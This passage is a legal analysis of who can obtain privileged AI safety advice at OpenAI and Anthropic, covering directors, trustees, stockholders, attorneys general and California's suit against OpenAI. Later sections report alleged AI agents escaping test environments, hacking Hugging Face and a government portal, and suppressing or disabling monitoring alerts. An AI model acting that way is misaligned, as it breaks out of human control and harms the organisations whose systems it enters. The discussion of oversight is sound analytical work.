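A stockholder who gets past the list still has to overcome privilege. The main way to do that comes from *Garner v. Wolfinbarger* (1970). Stockholders of an Alabama insurance company said they had been defrauded when they bought its shares, and they wanted to know what its lawyer had advised. A federal appeals court reasoned that managers run a company for its stockholders and shouldn't always be able to hide legal advice from them. It let stockholders see the advice if they could show good cause.

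Laster's list of factors includes how many stockholders are asking, how much they own, whether they are sincere, and whether their claim is plausible. Judges also consider whether the alleged conduct was criminal, illegal or only of doubtful legality. The stockholders should need the advice and be unable to get it elsewhere, and they should be able to identify it rather than search for anything that might help them. Advice about the stockholders' own lawsuit is harder to get, as is anything that would reveal trade secrets.

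The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Wal-Mart v. IBEW* (2014). The New York Times had reported in 2012 that Wal-Mart's Mexican subsidiary had paid bribes and that senior executives had shut down an internal investigation. A union pension fund demanded records of how the company had handled the investigation. The court ordered Wal-Mart to produce privileged documents because the fund had a plausible claim, had asked for specific material and couldn't find out elsewhere what the executives and lawyers had done. But it called the exception to privilege "narrow, exacting, and intended to be very difficult to satisfy".

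A pension fund asking for the safeguards memorandum after a launch would have much in its favor. The release would be apparently illegal, the fund would be requesting a single identified document, and the company could black out how testers had got past the safeguards. But the fund would have to know that the memorandum existed. In *Wal-Mart*, the stockholder had learned of the documents from newspaper reports. Some of those documents came from officers' files, which have been much harder to inspect since 2025. Stockholders who sue first can still demand such files in discovery, but they have to write a convincing complaint without them.

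Inspection is also slow. Wal-Mart's stockholders waited more than two years from their demand to the final ruling. Meanwhile, another group sued in Arkansas without waiting for the documents and lost. The Delaware courts held in 2018 that this loss bound the stockholders who had waited. Section 220 can help establish afterwards why a company launched a model, but an outside investor can't expect to obtain a memorandum through it three weeks before the launch.

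Anthropic's trust is also a stockholder, so it could use section 220 and *Garner*. It has no economic stake, but a judge should give more weight to its power to elect most of the board and its role, in part, of protecting people other than stockholders.

### Who can see the trustees' own advice

Anthropic's trustees may also have advice of their own, separate from the company's, for example on whether they may remove a director who voted for the launch. Other people may want to read that advice, and the fiduciary exception, which began in trust law, can be used against the trustees to get it. The exception does not help the trustees get Anthropic's memorandum.

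The leading American case is *Riggs National Bank v. Zimmer*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 1976. Beneficiaries suing the trustees of a family trust wanted a legal memorandum that the trustees had obtained earlier, when the trust faced a possible tax dispute. The trustees had paid for it with the trust's money, and nobody had yet threatened to sue them. The court ordered them to hand it over, reasoning that the beneficiaries were the lawyer's real clients because he had written the memorandum for their benefit. Trustees also have a duty to tell beneficiaries how they are running the trust. However, advice that trustees obtain to defend themselves against the beneficiaries stays privileged.

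The Supreme Court limited the fiduciary exception in *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation* (2011). The tribe accused the federal government of mismanaging money it held in trust for the tribe, and asked to see the legal advice the government had received. The Court refused to order disclosure. Despite the trust, the tribe was not the lawyers' real client, because the government had sought the advice as a sovereign applying its own laws and had paid for it with public money. The government also owed only the disclosure duties it had accepted by statute.

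Delaware has also narrowed the exception. Under section 3333 of title 12, a trustee who hires a lawyer over an actual or possible claim against her can pay from the trust's funds without giving up privilege, even if the advice also guided her in running the trust. The statute covers much of what Anthropic's trustees would ask a lawyer before removing a director, since a stockholder might sue them over the removal. It probably doesn't cover routine advice, such as how to fill a vacancy.

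The California Supreme Court rejected the fiduciary exception to attorney-client privilege in *Wells Fargo Bank v. Superior Court* (2000). It held that judges can't add to the exceptions listed in the state's evidence code, which don't include this one. The trustee is the lawyer's client, regardless of who pays the fees. Trustees must still report facts about the trust to beneficiaries, but they don't have to disclose what their lawyers said about those facts.

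*Riggs* is hard to apply to a purpose trust like Anthropic's, because both of the court's reasons depend on beneficiaries and the trust has none. To see the trustees' legal advice, Anthropic and the stockholders who can enforce the trust agreement would have to argue that they stand in the beneficiaries' place. Anthropic might add that it paid for the advice. A better view is that a right to enforce the trust doesn't make someone the lawyer's client. Anthropic's outside counsel designed the trust partly as a check on the company, and the trustees could hardly check the company if it could read their legal advice on how to do so.

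A court could still let an enforcer see advice on routine administration if it thought nobody could otherwise supervise the trustees. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted but Delaware has not, a court can appoint someone to enforce a purpose trust whose terms don't name an enforcer. An independent person in that role would have a better claim to the advice than Amazon. New trustees don't need the exception, because they normally take control of their predecessors' advice on running the trust.

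### Which state's law applies

OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated in Delaware and have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a dispute could be heard in a Delaware, California or federal court.

Delaware law probably governs who may inspect the company's records, because courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs. A stockholder of Juul, an e-cigarette maker then based in California, tried to inspect its records under California's statute. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2020 that he had to use Delaware's statute, section 220, according to the law firm Duane Morris. The court left open whether stockholders can sign away their rights under section 220. That question matters at a company that writes the terms on which its employees receive stock.

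Courts are less consistent about which privilege law applies. Federal judges apply federal privilege law to federal claims. On state-law claims, each court decides which state's privilege rules to follow, and a California judge might well apply California's to advice that a San Francisco lawyer gave there.

| Who wants the advice | Delaware courts | California courts | Federal courts, on federal claims |
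| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Former director, for advice from her time on the board | The company can't claim privilege against her | No clear rule | Most let the company claim privilege |
| Stockholder with good cause | May get it under *Garner* | Appeals courts have rejected *Garner* | Many follow *Garner* |
| Trust beneficiary, for the trustees' advice on running the trust | May get it under *Riggs*, subject to section 3333 | Can't get it, under *Wells Fargo* | Usually may get it, but *Jicarilla* excludes the government's tribal trusts |

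The first row depends on who the client is, which is disputed. Laster acknowledges that most American courts treat the company as the client and its directors as agents, who lose access when they leave. These courts rely on *Weintraub*, which gave control of the privilege to a company's current managers. Laster thinks this confuses who controls the privilege with whom it can be asserted against. New managers can decide to withhold a document from outsiders, but Weiss was an insider when the lawyers wrote it.

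Overseers who can choose where to sue for the company's advice will therefore usually prefer Delaware, while trustees trying to protect their own advice would prefer California.

### Five people ask for the memorandum

The table assumes that Delaware law applies and that, except where it mentions a lawsuit, each person asks for the safeguards memorandum before anyone has sued over the launch.

| Person | Likely outcome | How settled |
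| --- | --- | --- |
| A director of the PBC | Gets it, unless she agreed otherwise, the board openly formed a committee without her, or she knows she is adverse on the matter | Settled by decades of Court of Chancery rulings |
| The chair of OpenAI's SSC | Gets it if it goes to the PBC's directors; if only executives have it, he can ask through the Foundation | His contractual right to the directors' papers is express; that it covers privileged advice, and reaches executives' files, is inference |
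| An LTBT trustee | Can probably hear about it from a director the trust elected; the company may refuse a direct request | Inference from *Hyde Park* and *Icahn*; a code of conduct or the trust agreement could change it |
| A former director | Can't inspect it after leaving, but can get it in a lawsuit if the firm wrote it during her tenure and it is relevant | Settled in the Court of Chancery; most other courts disagree |
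| A stockholder | Probably can't get it while only executives have it; if it reached the board, needs good cause under *Garner* | The rules are settled; applying them to an AI safety memorandum is inference |

The trustee helps choose the majority of the board, yet her clearest way to get the memorandum is through a director who may not have heard of it.

In practice, she could ask for the facts instead. The test log isn't privileged, so a director could tell her that testers got usable help in 11 of 200 attempts, and that she should ask for the log, without repeating what any lawyer wrote. The company might refuse to share it as confidential, but it would have to explain why a trustee can't see evidence about the safety of its own product. If she got the log, her technical adviser could judge whether the safeguards were adequate. She wouldn't have the law firm's view that a launch would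 be illegal, but she could ask her own lawyer whether it would be.

The company may also have wrongly labeled the document as privileged. Laster observed that companies often start by claiming privilege over anything on which they have copied a lawyer, and sometimes over communications that involved no lawyer. The company may withdraw its refusal once it has to justify it line by line.

### Whether access makes the advice worse

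Companies object that lawyers and executives will be less candid if other people may read what they write. The Nevada Supreme Court accepted this argument when it refused to follow Delaware's rule on former directors, warning of "a perverse chilling effect" on communications between managers and lawyers.

In *Hyde Park*, Laster gave several reasons to doubt that sharing legal advice with directors would deter companies from seeking it. Companies have strong reasons to consult lawyers, since they get useful advice, a defense based on having relied on it, and a chance to withhold documents from opponents. Disputes with directors over privilege are rare. Sharing advice with a director doesn't give outsiders access to it, and a judge can order that producing it in one case doesn't waive privilege in another. He also noted that Delaware has treated directors as joint clients since 1987, and that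 companies there claim privilege more than ever.

That experience shows that companies still hire lawyers, but it is weaker evidence of what the lawyers put in writing. A general counsel who expected directors to read the memorandum might ask the firm for a phone call instead, and the change would not show up as a drop in claims of privilege. This could harm safety, because a written conclusion that the safeguards are inadequate is much harder to forget or soften than one given by phone.

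Even so, the objection is weak against directors. They make the decision that the advice is about, and advice that executives will give only if directors can't read it isn't much use to the board. Kramer Levin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Confirms Directors’ Right to Access Company’s Privileged Information* quotes the court's answer in *WeWork* that such concerns "must give way to the ultimate authority of the board of directors". A director also owes the company fiduciary duties, so it can sue her if she misuses what she reads.

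The objection is much stronger against ordinary stockholders. Anyone can buy a share in a listed company, including a competitor or someone planning to sue it, and small stockholders generally owe the company no duty of loyalty. If every stockholder could read the memorandum, it would effectively be public. *Garner* requires stockholders to show good cause before they get access, which seems about right.

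Trustees and the SSC's chair are much closer to directors. There are few of them, they have no shares to trade, they owe fiduciary duties to a trust or a charity, and a contract can require them to keep the advice secret. The remaining risk is that they might use the advice against the executives who asked for it, but their positions exist so that they can replace directors and halt releases. If an executive is less frank with a lawyer because the trustees might find out that the safeguards don't work, the trustees probably need to know about that executive.

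Some secrecy from overseers is still justified. If Anthropic's lawyers advise it on a dispute with the trustees, the trustees shouldn't read that advice, just as Anthropic shouldn't read theirs. The two sides need a way to separate this advice from advice about a model, because a company could describe almost any unwelcome memo as preparation for a dispute.

### Clauses that would settle the doubtful cases

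A few sentences in the trust agreement, the Foundation's contract with the PBC and the two companies' codes of conduct could resolve most of these doubts. Anthropic hasn't published the trust agreement and OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so some of this language may already exist.

The most valuable clause for the trustees would give them the advice directly: "The company will give the trustees any legal advice on whether a model or its safeguards are safe or lawful, within two business days of any officer receiving it." It should say "any officer" because in the example the memorandum never reached a director. A second clause should permit the directors the trust elects to discuss such advice with the trustees "despite any policy or code of conduct", since a director could otherwise end up in Teno's position.

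OpenAI needs a smaller change, because the memorandum of understanding already gives the SSC's chair what the PBC's directors receive. The contract could add that this "includes privileged advice, and advice on safety and security that the company has given only to its officers". It should also let the chair stay in the room while lawyers advise the PBC's board on safety, and give Christiano the same rights for as long as he serves.

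Both companies would want an exception for their own disputes with an overseer. The exception should cover only "advice about a claim between the company and the person asking". If a document mixes such advice with advice about a model, the company should still have to produce the rest of the document. Someone other than the general counsel has to decide what falls within the exception. A retired judge, chosen in advance, could read the document privately and rule within three days.

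A contract between a company and its overseers can't bind a court, so it can't guarantee that advice shared with them stays privileged against outsiders. A Delaware judge might accept a clause stating that disclosure "waives nothing" while a Californian judge might not. The company would be safer if its engagement letters named the trustees or the Foundation as joint clients for advice on model safety, or if both sides signed a common-interest agreement, though neither is certain to work. Sharing the memorandum could let a plaintiff obtain it, which would do the company real harm. The company should decide beforehand whether to accept that risk for the sake of better oversight.

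The trustees should protect their own advice in the same document: "Legal advice to the trustees belongs to the trustees, whoever pays for it, and no person's right to enforce this trust includes a right to see it." This clause would change little under California law. In Delaware, it would remove most of the doubt that *Riggs* leaves, though a court could still order the trustees to disclose advice if it suspected them of serious misconduct.

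Former directors also need a clause, because they lose their right to inspect on the day they leave, and Weiss's colleagues showed how quickly that can happen. The company could let a former director read advice from her tenure for six years, under supervision and without taking copies, if she needs it to respond to an accusation or a regulator. A director who knew she could still prove what she had been told would have less reason to fear removal.

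These rights are of little use if the answer arrives after the launch, so the contract could bar the company from releasing a model until the overseer has had the relevant advice for five business days. An executive who wanted to launch on schedule would then have a good reason to hand over the memorandum early.

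## Obtaining advice as an attorney general, investigator or court

Trustees and stockholders can see a company's documents only if a contract or corporate law gives them the right. A state attorney general can order the company to hand over documents it never agreed to share, and a court can punish it for refusing. But the company can claim attorney-client privilege against governments too. In the invented case, an investigator would probably get the test log within a few months but might never read the law firm's 14-page memorandum on the safeguards.

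### Powers over a charity's assets

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. Section 12588 of the Government Code, which is part of that act, lets him investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its founding documents. He can order anyone with relevant knowledge or documents, including a company the charity controls, to testify under oath and hand over the documents. He has to go to a judge only if the recipient refuses.

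The Act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General (2025) named OpenAI's nonprofit as one of these in the memorandum of understanding, which OpenAI signed. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that a Delaware corporation is outside the Act, although its lawyers made that argument about a related statute in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

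Bonta's office cited its duty to protect charitable assets well before any safety incident. In December 2024, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI about its plan to restructure, asking what the assets were worth and how OpenAI meant to transfer them, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The office declined to tell CalMatters whether OpenAI had replied by the January 8 deadline.

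Section 12588 was written mainly with money in mind, and several of the records it lists are financial, but it also covers papers and memoranda generally. It therefore seems to cover a log of dangerous answers from a model. OpenAI might argue that the legislature didn't mean that kind of record, but this seems weak because evidence that a model is unsafe bears directly on whether the Foundation is achieving its purpose of making advanced AI benefit everyone.

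Charity regulators are more familiar with self-dealing. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition sent Bonta a letter complaining about OpenAI's business with Cerebras, a chip company in which Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo own shares. The coalition argued that these holdings brought the deal under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which governs how a charity may approve a deal that benefits its directors. OpenAI could answer that the customer was its business, not the charity. Bonta could use section 12588 to find out who approved the deal and what they knew about the holdings.

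No attorney general has this kind of authority over Anthropic's mission. Anthropic's trust is not charitable, so the Act doesn't appear to cover it, and only stockholders can enforce the directors' balancing duty. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its corporate powers, but that is far too drastic a response to a missed safety warning.

Bonta can still investigate Anthropic as he can any business, using subpoenas and consumer-protection law. He would have a much weaker legal basis for asking whether the company was living up to its mission. If the trustees kept re-electing directors who ignored the safety team, for example, he would need some other legal reason to demand an explanation.

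### What OpenAI agreed to tell California

The memorandum adds three paragraphs of information rights to these general powers. Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year. Senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter, and more often "as needed". OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. The paragraph doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so Bonta has no express right to meet its chair, Zico Kolter.

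Paragraph 19 requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that materially weakens the Foundation's rights, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California.

Under paragraph 20, OpenAI's notice must include all the material facts. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21-day period. Bonta can request anything else material to his review and must receive it promptly. He can also hire experts and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation, but only to review the changes that require this notice. He couldn't use the paragraph to charge the Foundation for a laboratory to judge whether 11 usable answers in 200 attempts made a model dangerous.

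| Event | What the memorandum gives the attorney general |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation agrees to give up control of the PBC | 21 days' notice, all material facts and experts at the Foundation's expense |
| The Foundation changes the SSC's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
| OpenAI materially amends the contract that gives the SSC its approval right | A prompt copy |
| The SSC delays a model, or drops its objection to one | No notice |
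| OpenAI loosens its Preparedness Framework | No notice |
| An agent escapes during a test | No notice |
| OpenAI closes a safety team | No notice |

These terms protect OpenAI's structure but leave most of its safety decisions to be discussed at the quarterly meetings. About 46 days passed between the first sign of trouble in the Hugging Face incident and the start of the break-in, so both could have fallen between two meetings. Bonta can ask for an extra meeting, but he would first have to know that something had happened. State law separately requires developers to report some incidents.

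The memorandum also has no clause on privilege. It doesn't require OpenAI to share legal advice with Bonta's office, and it doesn't protect advice that OpenAI chooses to share.

In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He can't cancel it alone, because ending it requires both sides' written consent. But his promise not to oppose the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If he found that OpenAI had hidden a serious problem in October 2025, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. The escapes of 2026 came later and wouldn't on their own prove that OpenAI had hidden anything.

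### From a subpoena to a court order

Suppose the company in the invented case launches its model on schedule, and Bonta wants to know what its executives had been told. He serves a subpoena for every document about the model's safeguards from the three months before the launch.

The company's lawyers collect and sort the documents. They have to give Bonta the test log, the safety team's memo and the board minutes, perhaps with a few lines of legal advice blacked out.

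The lawyers withhold the law firm's memorandum as privileged and list it on a privilege log, a table that gives each withheld document's date, author, recipients, general subject and the protection claimed. The entry might describe a 14-page memorandum from outside counsel to the general counsel, copied to the chief executive, with the subject "legal advice regarding planned release".

Bonta would learn from that line that the company had asked about the launch three weeks beforehand, that the answer was 14 pages long, and that no director received it. The log exists partly to let an investigator ask about documents he would not otherwise know about, but a company can defeat that purpose by describing hundreds of documents in the same few words.

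If Bonta thinks the company is withholding too much, he can ask a California superior court to enforce the subpoena. The judge will normally check that Bonta has authority to investigate the subject, that the request is reasonably specific and that the documents are relevant. The company has to show that the memorandum is privileged, and Bonta then has to show that the company waived the privilege or that an exception applies.

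A California judge generally has to decide this without reading the memorandum. In *Costco* (2009), the state supreme court protected a law firm's whole opinion letter and held that the trial judge should not have made Costco show it to a court-appointed referee. Federal judges can read disputed documents privately, and often do. The California rule protects clients better, but under it the judge has to rely heavily on the company's description of the document.

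The judge might order the company to produce the document, in full or with redactions, or might let the company withhold it. A company that disobeys an order risks fines for contempt. Because disclosure can't be undone, the company can also ask a higher court to step in before it complies. The dispute could easily continue after the model is no longer on the market.

### Privilege against a supervisor

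Bonta might argue that he shouldn't face these obstacles at OpenAI because he supervises the charity that controls it. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990). The commission, which sets the gas company's rates, wanted the contract analysis that the company's lawyers had written, to help it decide whether the company had acted reasonably. The court held that the commission's broad powers over the company did not override attorney-client privilege.

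A utility commission probably supervises a gas company more closely than any attorney general supervises a charity. Section 12588 lets California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demand papers, but it doesn't override privilege. Under *Wells Fargo*, California judges can't create their own exceptions to privilege.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, might have a better argument because she represents the OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries. She could ask for the Foundation's legal advice under *Riggs*, as the beneficiaries of a family trust did. The argument would cover only the Foundation's own advice on running the charity, such as whether it may halt a launch, and not the PBC's advice, which belongs to a different client. No court has decided whether the argument applies to OpenAI.

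### When the client wants help with a fraud

The crime-fraud exception removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's services to commit or plan a crime or fraud. It applies even if the lawyer does not know what the client is planning. Advice about something the client has already done stays privileged, so that people who have broken the law can still get legal help.

The safeguards memorandum probably falls outside the exception. The general counsel asked whether a launch would be lawful, which is a proper reason to seek legal advice. The firm's answer that the launch would probably break a safety statute doesn't change the purpose of the question, even if the chief executive ignores the answer. A violation that carries only civil penalties also may not be a crime.

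But the chief executive might then write back, "Draft a statement for customers saying that independent tests found the safeguards adequate," knowing that this is false and wanting customers to rely on it. The exception could cover that email and the lawyers' drafts. The original memorandum might stay privileged, even though it would be the best evidence that he knew the truth.

In California, the investigator must use other evidence to make an initial case for the exception, and show that the communication he wants is related to the fraud. He might combine the public statement with the test log and testimony from a safety team member. Federal courts make this a little easier. Under *United States v. Zolin* (1989), a judge may read the document privately once the investigator has offered enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that it may reveal a crime or fraud.

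Proving deception under California's consumer-protection law doesn't necessarily establish the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. A business practice can be "fraudulent" under that law if it is likely to mislead the public, even if nobody meant it to. For the exception, California courts have looked for an intent to deceive. Bonta could therefore win a case over a company's safety claims without being entitled to any of its legal advice.

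### Sharing advice voluntarily

A company may want to show a government its lawyers' report, to earn credit for cooperating or to end an investigation sooner. But anyone else suing the company may then demand the report too. The Associated Press counted at least eight states that were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when Bonta brought his case.

Some companies have asked courts to recognize selective waiver, under which a client could show privileged material to a government and still withhold it from everyone else. Courts have disagreed about whether to allow it, sometimes over the same documents. In 1999 McKesson HBOC, a drug distributor, announced that a newly acquired software company had recorded revenue improperly. Its share price collapsed and investors sued. McKesson's lawyers interviewed staff, wrote a report, and gave the report and interview notes to federal regulators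 and prosecutors who had agreed to keep them confidential.

In *Saito v. McKesson* (2002), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that McKesson had not lost work-product protection against a stockholder by sharing material with the government. Chancellor William Chandler thought that companies would cooperate less with law enforcement if every plaintiff could then obtain what they shared, and that McKesson reasonably expected secrecy because it had a confidentiality agreement. But in *McKesson v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that McKesson had waived both work-product protection and attorney-client privilege. The company and the government had no common interest that could justify the sharing, because the government might have prosecuted the company. The court also reasoned that if California wanted selective waiver, the legislature should create it.

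*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) settled for federal courts in California that voluntarily giving privileged documents to the government waives the privilege against other parties. DC Comics was in a dispute with Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators, over the rights to the character. Somebody had taken documents from Toberoff's office and sent them to DC. He asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft, and after they sent a subpoena and promised confidentiality, he gave them copies of the documents. The appeals court held that he had waived the privilege against DC. The subpoena didn't make the disclosure involuntary, because he had invited the investigation and never objected to producing the documents.

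The California approach seems more faithful to the purpose of privilege, which is to encourage people to speak frankly to lawyers, not to prosecutors. But it works badly for safety. An attorney general who wants to know why a developer launched a dangerous model may be the most useful outside reader of its lawyers' report, but it is too risky for the company to show it to them.

California doesn't treat disclosure under coercion as a waiver. In a 2008 case brought by the University of California, an appeals court protected documents that energy companies had given to federal agencies, because the companies had faced serious consequences for refusing. A developer that receives a subpoena should therefore object in writing and hand over the memorandum only if the government insists. Handing it over at a friendly meeting under paragraph 18 would carry a much greater risk of waiver.

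Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) sometimes offers stronger protection. Under it, a federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with a case before her does not waive privilege, and the order binds every other federal and state court. A private agreement between a company and a government binds only the parties who sign it.

The rule requires a pending federal case, so it wouldn't help OpenAI share advice with Bonta during an investigation or in a state-court lawsuit. When drafting the rule, federal rule-makers considered a general protection for companies that share material with the government, but Congress didn't enact one.

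Federal law already lets banks give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against other people. A similar law for AI developers would make it much easier for an attorney general to see safety advice, with little harm to companies, provided that it covered only the officials responsible for overseeing them. It wouldn't force a developer to share anything, but a developer could no longer cite the risk of losing privilege in other lawsuits as a reason for refusing.

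### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, 2026, as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena.

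The complaint lists the Foundation, the PBC and 100 unnamed defendants whom the state can identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices and letting agents into other organizations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a large number of people.

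Neither claim is based on the memorandum or on charity law. Bonta may have found consumer-protection law easier to use, since it provides for penalties and doesn't require him to prove what the Foundation's directors owed the public. The memorandum gave him regular meetings with OpenAI, but the lawsuit relies on powers he has over every business in the state, so he could have brought much the same case against Anthropic or any other developer whose agents had done the same things.

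California says OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI hid 53 attacks, since many of the incidents may have been minor and the two sides may have counted differently. Pusateri said the company had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to its allegation that in June an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

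The state also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If that account is right, OpenAI's monitoring caught the escape, but its controls failed to stop the run promptly.

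### What the state says it could not learn

Bonta's lawyers say that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports their claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. They say these contained only "high-level descriptions of select security incidents". The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI also left detailed questions unanswered. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

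None of the published accounts describes a dispute over privilege. Privilege would be a poor reason to withhold most of what the state says is missing, because the date of an escape, the model involved and the systems it entered are facts rather than communications with lawyers. The external communications had already left the company, so attorney-client privilege would rarely justify blacking out parts of them. Trade secrets, personal data or details that could help a hacker seem likelier reasons.

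Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena. By suing instead, he gained access to discovery, which lets each side demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow warned that this depends on the case not settling first, though a settlement could also require OpenAI to publish such an account.

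Suing the Foundation as well as the PBC lets the state seek records directly from the overseer, including the SSC's minutes and the papers that staff sent to Kolter. The state can also seek Kolter's testimony about what he knew before July. Most of the documents would be ordinary business records. The Foundation could withhold legal advice, but it couldn't make the minutes privileged by having a lawyer attend the meeting.

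Some records may be incomplete or not exist. The Associated Press reported that the state cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The count of 80 therefore covers only the escapes OpenAI noticed. An investigator who gets every log would still have to ask how much the monitoring missed.

Employees could supply some of the missing information. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information to come forward, and it accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An engineer can tell the office what she saw in a test. But the privilege belongs to OpenAI, so if she also repeats what the company's lawyers told her, she may expose herself to a claim and start a dispute over whether the state can use the information.

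### What the court could order

The state wants an order to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000.

The total could be far higher for the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person deceived. If a million people were deceived, the penalties could reach $2.5 billion per defendant. Nuisance claims can also be expensive. In a California case over lead paint, a trial judge ordered three manufacturers to pay $1.15 billion to clean up old houses, and they settled for $305 million after an appeal.

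An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. A judge could require monitoring on every test run, an automatic stop after an escape, and regular reports to Bonta's office. Such an order could require the incident notices that the memorandum lacks, and OpenAI would face contempt if it failed to send them. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

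### Other investigators

OpenAI faces demands from many other governments, and most of them seek facts rather than legal advice. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company about advertising, children, health data and models' tendency to flatter users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Fifteen states later demanded that the company preserve its Hugging Face records, Myrow reports. A preservation demand doesn't require the company to hand over documents, but it makes destroying them much riskier.

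The wording of a subpoena determines whose files a company must search. In August, the office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) addressed a subpoena to OpenAI's general counsel that defined "OpenAI" to include the Foundation. Without that definition, the company could have searched only the business's files and left out whatever the nonprofit's directors had received.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has opened an investigation of the whole AI industry. It can demand documents and written answers without a court order, but if a company resists, it has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Companies that withhold documents as privileged must list them, much as they would for a state. Disputes usually stay private unless the company formally asks the commission to withdraw or narrow a demand, because those requests normally become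 public. If the FTC goes to court, the judge could use Rule 502(d) to let the company share advice without waiving privilege elsewhere. The FTC's authority generally covers businesses but not charities, so it would have an easier case against the PBC than against the Foundation.

Congressional committees have long maintained that they don't have to respect attorney-client privilege, because courts developed it and Congress makes its own rules. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep the privilege, but its decision didn't depend on that point. If a House committee demanded the safeguards memorandum, its chair might reject the company's claim of privilege and threaten a contempt vote.

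A company that gave in at once might lose the privilege against everyone. It would do better to object formally, offer the test log and let the engineers testify. Congress has already learned useful facts about safety without reading legal advice. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups testified that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

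## Reporting and publishing safety findings

An attorney general who subpoenas an AI developer needs a rough idea of what to ask for. Reporting laws reduce that need by requiring the company to disclose certain information at fixed times or after certain events. In the invented case, the company might have to disclose the testers' finding of usable help in 11 of 200 attempts to a regulator, investors or the public without a subpoena. But these laws serve different audiences, and some would let the company omit the finding.

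### Public benefit statements

Section 366 of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires a public benefit corporation to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

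The board therefore chooses both the goals and the measurements. It could measure public benefit by the number of hospitals using its model, report that number accurately, and leave out the test results. Section 366 sets no fine. A stockholder who received no statement could probably get a court to order one, but a selective statement would be much harder to challenge.

Anthropic does more than the statute requires. It published its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, and in the foreword Daniela Amodei promises a new report every year. The 2026 report assesses progress toward five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". It ends with about two pages of commentary from the LTBT, which gives the trustees a regular chance to address the public.

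Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. However, experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* point out that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Some of its goals, such as AI strengthening democracy, depend so much on other people that a bad result would be weak evidence about Anthropic's own conduct. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the station that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. A list of the launches Anthropic had delayed for safety, with the length and cost of each delay, would be a better measure of that than the foreword's examples of Claude helping health workers.

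### OpenAI's first mission report

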